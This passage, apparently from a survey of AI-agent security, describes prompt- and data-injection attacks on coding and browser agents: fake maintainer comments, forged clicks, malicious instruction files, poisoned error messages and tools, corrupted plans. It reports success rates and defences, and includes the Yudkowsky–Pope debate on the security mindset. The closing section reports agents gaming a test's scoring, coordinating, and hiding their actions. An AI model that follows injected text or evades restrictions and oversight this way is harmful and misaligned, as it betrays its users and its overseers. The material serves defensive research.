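| A GitHub comment that contains a second, fake comment from a project maintainer | Runs the attacker's command as the maintainer's fix | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |
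| A code contribution whose description includes a fake record of the agent inspecting harmless code | Merges the real, malicious code | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |

Most of these agents ask the user for approval before acting, but they repeat the mistake when they ask. Claude Code described the command as one the maintainer had suggested, and Claude in Chrome didn't say which button it was about to click.

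The attacker has to know how the agent formats its data. He can often find out by running the agent on his own machine. When a format existed only on the company's servers, the researchers used jailbreaks to make the models reveal it.

According to The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed that the agent data injection attack is valid. As of July, the researchers had heard of no shipped or planned fix, and there were no public reports of anyone using the attack. Nanobrowser's developers had not replied.

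### What helped against data injection

Choi and colleagues added 108 data injections to the 935 instruction injections in the AgentDojo benchmark and ran both sets on GPT-5.2 with several defences. The instruction injections succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases with any defence, while the data injections succeeded in up to 50.0%.

That contrast arises partly because the instruction injections were static and well known, while the data injections were new. The instruction injections succeeded in only 0.2% of cases even without an added defence, so GPT-5.2's own training had already dealt with them. The experiment shows that training against familiar attacks doesn't carry over to data injections, but it doesn't show that better-written instruction injections would fail.

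Defences that look for hostile instructions hardly helped. A newer version of PromptGuard detected none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck, a model that checks whether an agent's actions fit the user's request, let 45.4% succeed because the actions did fit. The injections succeeded 40.7% of the time against a plan-then-execute design and 25.0% of the time against CaMeL without data policies.

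The researchers report what the more useful defences cost:

| Defence | Data injection success | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict label tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

Random tags are the easiest of these defenses to add. The code adds a few unpredictable characters to every field name, such as "sender_f7x9k2", and tells the model to trust only fields with the right ending. OpenAI's Atlas browser resisted the button attack because it gives page elements random identifiers instead of sequential ones. The attacks that still succeeded mostly involved lists. If the owner asks for the total of her transactions, the model may include a fake one without checking its tag.

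CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. In its normal mode, 23.1% of attacks succeeded because a programming error removed the untrusted label from values that the quarantined model extracted from tool results. Removing suspicious punctuation from untrusted text stopped most attacks in the tests on single models, but it damaged web links and file paths that ordinary tasks needed.

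### Fixing the permitted values in advance

An attacker can also supply the information that decides which branch of a plan runs. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advert. Browsing plans usually include a step that closes such notices, so the agent clicked on the advert and went to the attacker's site.

Zingrillo and colleagues built COBRA in response to branch-steering attacks, which usually beat a plain dual-model design. The attacks failed every time against COBRA. Before the agent reads any web page, COBRA's planner lists the sites, operations and values that each branch may use. Ordinary code then checks every web request and tool call against that list. If a payment needs an account number that neither the user nor an approved source has provided, COBRA prompts the user for it.

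The result of zero successful attacks is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers counted an attack as successful only when the harmful action broke a constraint that applied at that point. The result shows that the checks work, but it is weaker evidence that the planner wrote the right constraints.

COBRA also needs a description of what each request does. When it had only a list of permitted sites, all 14 WASP attacks that used another operation on the same site succeeded. They all failed once COBRA had a description of the sites' operations, but few websites publish one. Planning blind also reduces the number of tasks completed. On 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% in an ordinary loop and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA.

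Some values are missing from the request that COBRA checks. If a shop's checkout request contains only product numbers, for example, COBRA has to read the price off the screen, where an advert may display a false one.

### Tasks that depend on a stranger's word

Some tasks need information that the agent can get only from a source an attacker can write to. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) gives the example of finding the GitHub repository that provides a certain function. The agent can check the answer only on GitHub, so treating the site as untrusted would make the task impossible.

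Claims of permission raise the same difficulty. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether that is true. The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had authorisation. Two PromptGuard classifiers told the versions apart about as well as guessing would, which is unsurprising because an honest claim and a lie can use the same words. An automated attacker that adjusted such details succeeded in 96.7% of cases against an email assistant that had resisted over 99% of static attacks.

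They argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some honest requests. An agent that rejects all claims of approval, for example, also rejects the true ones. This assumes the agent can't check the claims. For the refund, ordinary code could look for the approval in the accounting system, though somebody would have to build that connection and managers would have to record their approvals there. Code couldn't check an email's claim that an important client has been waiting since Monday, because no system records that.

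Coding agents constantly face such claims as error messages. *CARI* (Fu, Wu et al., 2026) assumes that an attacker controls one component of a shared project, such as a server that the victim's program calls. When the call fails, the server returns an error message with harmful advice on how to fix the problem. Across five models, the agents followed the advice in 94.8% of 3,000 trials. The attacks succeeded in 61.3% of trials on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code.

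The attack's success depended heavily on where the text appeared. With GPT-5.4-mini, the same wording succeeded in 8.9% of trials when it was in a file, 35.6% when it was in a log and 93.3% when it was in an error message that the agent's own action had triggered. An agent can't ignore error messages, because it needs them to find out what to repair.

General warnings in the prompt did little to stop these attacks. Explicit bans on certain operations worked much better but made the agents refuse a lot of legitimate work. Fu and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a system that ties each message to its sender's authority, so that a test server could report a failure but couldn't cause a change to the developer's files.

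For now, the usual response is to ask the user to approve the action, even though users can be deceived or grow tired of approval requests. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks of this kind the deepest open problem for defences that control an agent's actions, and note that nobody has worked out which of these tasks can be made secure.

### False answers without a tool call

An attacker may only need to change what the agent tells its user. Choi and colleagues connected Claude Code to a Slack workspace, where an ordinary member posted a message that included a fake one from the channel's administrator. When the user asked for a summary, Claude Code attributed its sensitive content to the administrator. ChatGPT and Claude also named the wrong sender when asked who had written an email. A check on outgoing messages or payments would have nothing to block in either case.

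Preventing harms of this kind was not one of CaMeL's goals. Choi and colleagues extended its policies to cover the final answer, and the 36.5% utility in strict mode was measured with that protection in place. A less drastic partial remedy would be to have ordinary code display the real sender beside each item in a summary, taking the name from the mail service rather than from the model. The owner would still have to look at the name, and it wouldn't help if the real sender was lying.

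Another option is to hide the text altogether. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaces adverts, reviews and comments with placeholders before the agent sees the page. A hidden review can't mislead the agent, but the agent also can't tell the user what the reviewers thought.

### Labels that start out wrong

Labels protect an agent only if the code assigns them correctly. The malicious AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder exploited a labelling mistake. Codex follows such files only in folders it trusts, but Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Codex then follows any AGENTS.md file in the folder, whoever put it there. In the researchers' tests, Codex ran the attacker's package in more than 90%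 of attempts. Claude Code was harder to fool, but a different file made it send its requests, including the user's login token, to the researchers' server about half the time.

An attacker can also forge a click to make an instruction appear to come from the user. Constantin reported in *AI agent security* (July 2026) that Claude for Chrome started any of nine built-in tasks when it detected a click, without checking that the user had made it. Another browser extension could forge the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail. The system then treated the instruction as coming from the user, the source that nearly every design in this field trusts most.

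The safest default is to treat all data as untrusted until its source is known. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES instead treats unlabeled data as trusted. A stricter default would make developers approve the instruction files in their own projects, and some would presumably do so without reading them. Even with that default, if a user pastes a stranger's text into her request, the system gives it the same label as her own words.

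### Corrupting the plan before it runs

Committing to a plan early helps only if the planner has read nothing hostile. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) attacks systems in which a planner divides up the work, an executor does it and a critic reviews it. The attacker disguises text as a tool's output or a retrieved document and adds it to what the planner reads. The text may replace the goal, reorder the steps, give false background facts or redefine the planner's role. One injection can affect every later step.

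Wang tested nine models in 3,479 runs and reports the highest attack success rate, 68%, for GPT-5. But an attack counts as successful when the critic flags the plan as drifted or unsafe, so a critic that detects more of these problems raises the rate. The results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B are more worrying because their critics approved at least 95% of the attacked plans, although these differed considerably from plans written without an attack. Some of the differences may be harmless, since a model can write two good plans for one task, but two judges built on other models also rated the attacked plans as a worse fit for the goal.

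In these tests one model played all three roles, and Wang argues that the critic therefore shared the planner's blind spots. Two proposed defences, one that checks each step against the original goal and one that compares the plan with a different model's plan, detected up to 100% of attacks in some settings. Both need extra model calls, and the comparison also needs a second model.

A dual-model design avoids this attack by keeping documents away from the planner, but the planner still has to read the descriptions of its tools, which leaves it open to tool poisoning. COBRA gives its planner only descriptions that the user has approved. It stores a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, and requests approval again after any change. Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on 1,223 cases with poisoned tools and report that its checks on calls blocked all 1,210 attacks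 that changed which tool the agent called or the arguments it passed. In the other 13, the agent made the correct call and the server secretly did something else with it. Task completion under attack fell from 100% to 79%, mostly because of poor plans.

A fingerprint can't reveal that a tool description was already malicious when the user approved it. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) has a quarantined model inspect each description when a website registers the tool, before the description can influence a plan. This may catch what the user missed, but it relies on a model to recognise hostile text.

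## How far do lessons from software security carry over to learned systems?

Every attack described so far had a person behind it, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who coined "ordinary paranoia", argues that the builders of advanced AI need the security mindset even if nobody attacks their system. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks that intuitions from computer security mislead people about AI. They disagree about the goals a model acquires in training, but very little about prompt injection.

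### Fewer assumptions

Yudkowsky set out his view in a fictional dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (November 2017). The argument has four steps:

1. *Search finds what chance misses.* A program that takes one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. At a billion random inputs a second, nobody would hit one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may be able to construct one.
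2. *The search matters more than the enemy.* Anything that strongly selects for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never considered.
3. *Designers can't list all those states.* Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one, so it fails against an attack nobody imagined.
4. *Designers should therefore remove assumptions.* The case for a system's safety should rest on a few plain facts that somebody can check.

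The dialogue's main example is a computer that checks passwords. An ordinary paranoid programmer encrypts the password file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. Hiding seven keys would add little, because an attacker who can read two can probably read the rest the same way. A better design stores only a hash of each password, from which nobody can feasibly recover the password. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file still has no password to type, so the designer no longer has to assume that the file stays secret. Yudkowsky would protect the file anyway, but only as a second line of defence.

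He also suggests writing down the assumptions that remain, without words such as "secure" or "enough". "Nobody can guess the password" might become two statements with numbers an engineer can check: every password is as hard to guess as a random choice from 2⁵⁰ possibilities, and no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. If both are true, the chance of a correct guess is about 1 in 1,100. The second statement needs support from other numbers the engineer can check, such as a limit of one guess per second on each connection. An attacker with 300,000 connections for a month would then get about 780 billion guesses.

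The mail assistant's developer can do the same. If she relies on a filter, she has to assume that no wording will get an injection past it, and attackers keep proving such assumptions wrong. With a list of permitted recipients, she has to assume that code checks every route out of the system, that only the owner can edit the list, and that nobody on it is a thief. EchoLeak showed that these assumptions can also be wrong, but she can investigate them one at a time.

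### A search without an attacker

Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), extends the argument to any complex system under "strong external or internal optimization pressures". The internal pressure comes from an AI that searches for the best way to achieve its goal. Yudkowsky also argues that developers can't add robustness at the end, and guesses that robustness adds at least 50% to development time or two years, whichever is less.

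Arbital's *AI safety mindset* explains why a search inside the system might cause the same difficulty as an attacker. An engineer who builds a bridge needs one design that stands up. A security engineer needs a design that defeats every attack an opponent could find:

there is a design d such that, for every attack a, a fails against d

Predicting what a powerful optimiser will do also requires a claim about every alternative. Suppose an AI takes whichever action scores highest by some measure, and its developer expects action o*. She is claiming that

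score(o) ≤ score(o*) for every action o open to the AI

A single action she overlooked can prove her wrong, as a single overlooked attack can defeat a security engineer.

The article's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that its makers would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. It would do this while working as designed, without any outside attacker. AIXI is a formula that no computer can run, so the example shows what follows from pure reward maximisation but provides little evidence about what today's training produces.

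Yudkowsky doesn't expect people to win a contest against an AI much more intelligent than they are. He thinks the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to do harm, with containment only as a backup. He therefore wants developers to use the security mindset before any adversary exists, so that they don't build one. For example, they should set a fail-safe default by writing code that suspends an AI after a fixed amount of self-improvement until a programmer approves more, rather than guess how fast it might improve overnight.

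A critic commenting on the article agreed that it is sensible to assume a system built to maximise something may do so very well, but found it much more speculative that training a system for one goal will produce a system with another. The critic also thought the article had only asserted that this resembles facing an attacker. Yudkowsky replied that evolution selected humans for reproductive success and produced people who mostly care about other things. He added that an advanced system with the wrong goal might pretend to have the right one.

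### Pope's objection

Pope's *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (March 2023) argues that machine learning is so strange that people should be wary of applying intuitions from security, or any other field, to it. Researchers can swap nearby layers of a language model and lose little performance, combine skills by adding together the weight changes from separate rounds of training, and double a model's size without redesigning anything else. Similar changes to a cryptographic protocol would usually ruin it.

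His examples support that caution, but they show that networks tolerate changes not meant to cause harm, which is a kind of reliability. They are weak evidence about changes that someone computes to cause a failure, such as adversarial inputs.

Pope also argues that training has no adversary. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. But a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time would be very close to a full solution, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights, won't adapt to defeat it. Pope thinks developers could reduce the remaining 1% by training several models and having them check one another. Yudkowsky's point about the seven keys suggests this may not work, because models trained on the same data by the same method may fail together.

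Pope also denies that good values require resistance to every possible input. He argues that torture or starvation could make almost any decent person act badly, but that decent people try to avoid such situations. An AI could likewise try to avoid inputs that would corrupt it. He adds that nobody would raise children by the security mindset, and illustrates this with an imagined parenting book that promises provable control over a child's goals.

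His last point is that security researchers can usually tell whether they have broken something, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about what a result means. *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, a post on Pope's side, objects that security professionals give credit for a flaw only when somebody demonstrates it. It says that almost none of the failures predicted for AI had met that standard, apart from a few in toy systems.

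### Where the two sides differ

Readers who disagreed with Pope replied that the AI itself is the intelligence to worry about. A training method may work on a model that can't reason about it and fail on one that can. Pope answered that the mathematics of training isn't an opponent, but agreed that a misaligned AI would be one and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. His critics think that most training goals would produce such an AI, so developers need the mindset when they choose the goals. (On parenting, one reader recommended looking into childproofing.)

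People still disagree about how often training produces a system that works against its developers. A comparison with passwords can't settle this, because the disagreement is about what training does.

The case for applying the security mindset to prompt injection doesn't depend on whether lessons from software security carry over to learned systems in general. Pope himself says that some users will search for inputs that make a deployed model misbehave, and his remark about measures that block 99% of attacks fits what happened to the filters Nasr and colleagues tested. Testers can also usually tell whether an injection has succeeded.

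elspood, who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, argues for applying security experience more widely. *Security Mindset* (2022) describes an organisation whose website had the same cross-site scripting flaw at every annual test. Its programmers kept filtering out the attack strings in the latest report instead of encoding the output correctly, which would have removed the flaw. elspood still recommends keeping lists of known attacks, because the software industry needed many examples before it understood the right fix.

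Lasting fixes in software security took away programmers' opportunities to make mistakes. elspood found ways to make it impossible for programmers to introduce roughly 80% of web vulnerabilities. Buffer overflows, for instance, disappeared from web applications when programmers lost direct access to memory management. The best predictor of an organisation's rate of security defects was how strongly its leaders supported security work. One company threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a security defect without fixing it.

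These lessons apply readily to agents. Extending a filter after each reported injection repeats the website's mistake, and withholding a dangerous tool works like withholding access to memory. This experience gives less support to elspood's further conclusion that an unaligned superintelligence would by default destroy humanity. One of elspood's reasons is that few substantial programs could survive a year of million-dollar rewards for finding flaws. But those rewards pay people to search, and Pope disputes that anything searches as hard for flaws in a model's training.

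### Patching a program and retraining a model

Even where the attacker is real, a flaw in a learned system is harder to fix in isolation than one in ordinary software. A programmer who finds an SQL injection flaw can rewrite the vulnerable query and leave the rest of the program alone. If a model obeys instructions injected into an email, there is no faulty line to rewrite. The developer can retrain the model, but this changes numbers the model also uses for other work, so it may get worse at ordinary tasks, as He and colleagues' Llama agent did.

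A developer will also find it harder to confirm a repair in a language model than in conventional software. A working SQL injection normally works every time until somebody fixes the flaw, but a model may follow an instruction injected through an email on one run and ignore it on the next. Suppose an injection succeeds in 2% of runs and retraining doesn't change that rate. If the developer then tries the injection 20 times, she has a 67% chance of seeing no successes. She would need 149 runs without a success to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 2%.

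Unlike elspood's filters, which stopped only strings that matched a pattern, a model can learn to resist attacks that nobody listed, as PIPETTE's agent did with static injections from outside its training. Developers can't easily predict how far this resistance extends. GPT-5.2, for example, did not reliably resist Choi and colleagues' fake data records.

The gradients that developers use in training also help attackers. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," a security researcher said in the FAR.AI talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Gradients also make it easy to test defences for image classifiers, but they help much less with agents.

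### Restrictions with no attacker outside

In 2026, agents worked around restrictions without any attack from an outsider. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found this for OpenAI's agents in August, and Anthropic reported it of Claude in October.

Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that the agents first aimed to get around the automated scoring of a cybersecurity test, and that many treated their assigned tasks as impossible. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a search can find security holes even when there is no attacker. In 2023 Pope wrote that "ChatGPT isn't trying to jailbreak itself". Developers can't assume the same of these agents, so they need sandboxes that are secure against the agent inside as well as against instructions in a stranger's email.

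In the OpenAI case, the agents' task was to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do. The case therefore doesn't show that the agents had a lasting hostile goal, or that training itself had become an adversary. Pope's general answer to behaviour learned from rewards is to stop rewarding it, which might work for cheating, provided the developers notice it.

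Such behaviour is no longer confined to toy systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, had documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some tried to hide what they had done. This count doesn't measure how often agents behave this way or explain why they do. METR wants independent researchers to trace the motives behind serious cases back to training conditions. Their findings would be better evidence on the dispute than either side had in 2023.

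Investigators may have to rely on the kind of system they are investigating. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that METR's team used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hack, to search the records. The team noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any. Yudkowsky would want an investigation that didn't assume the model was honest, but the team had no time to read the records by hand.
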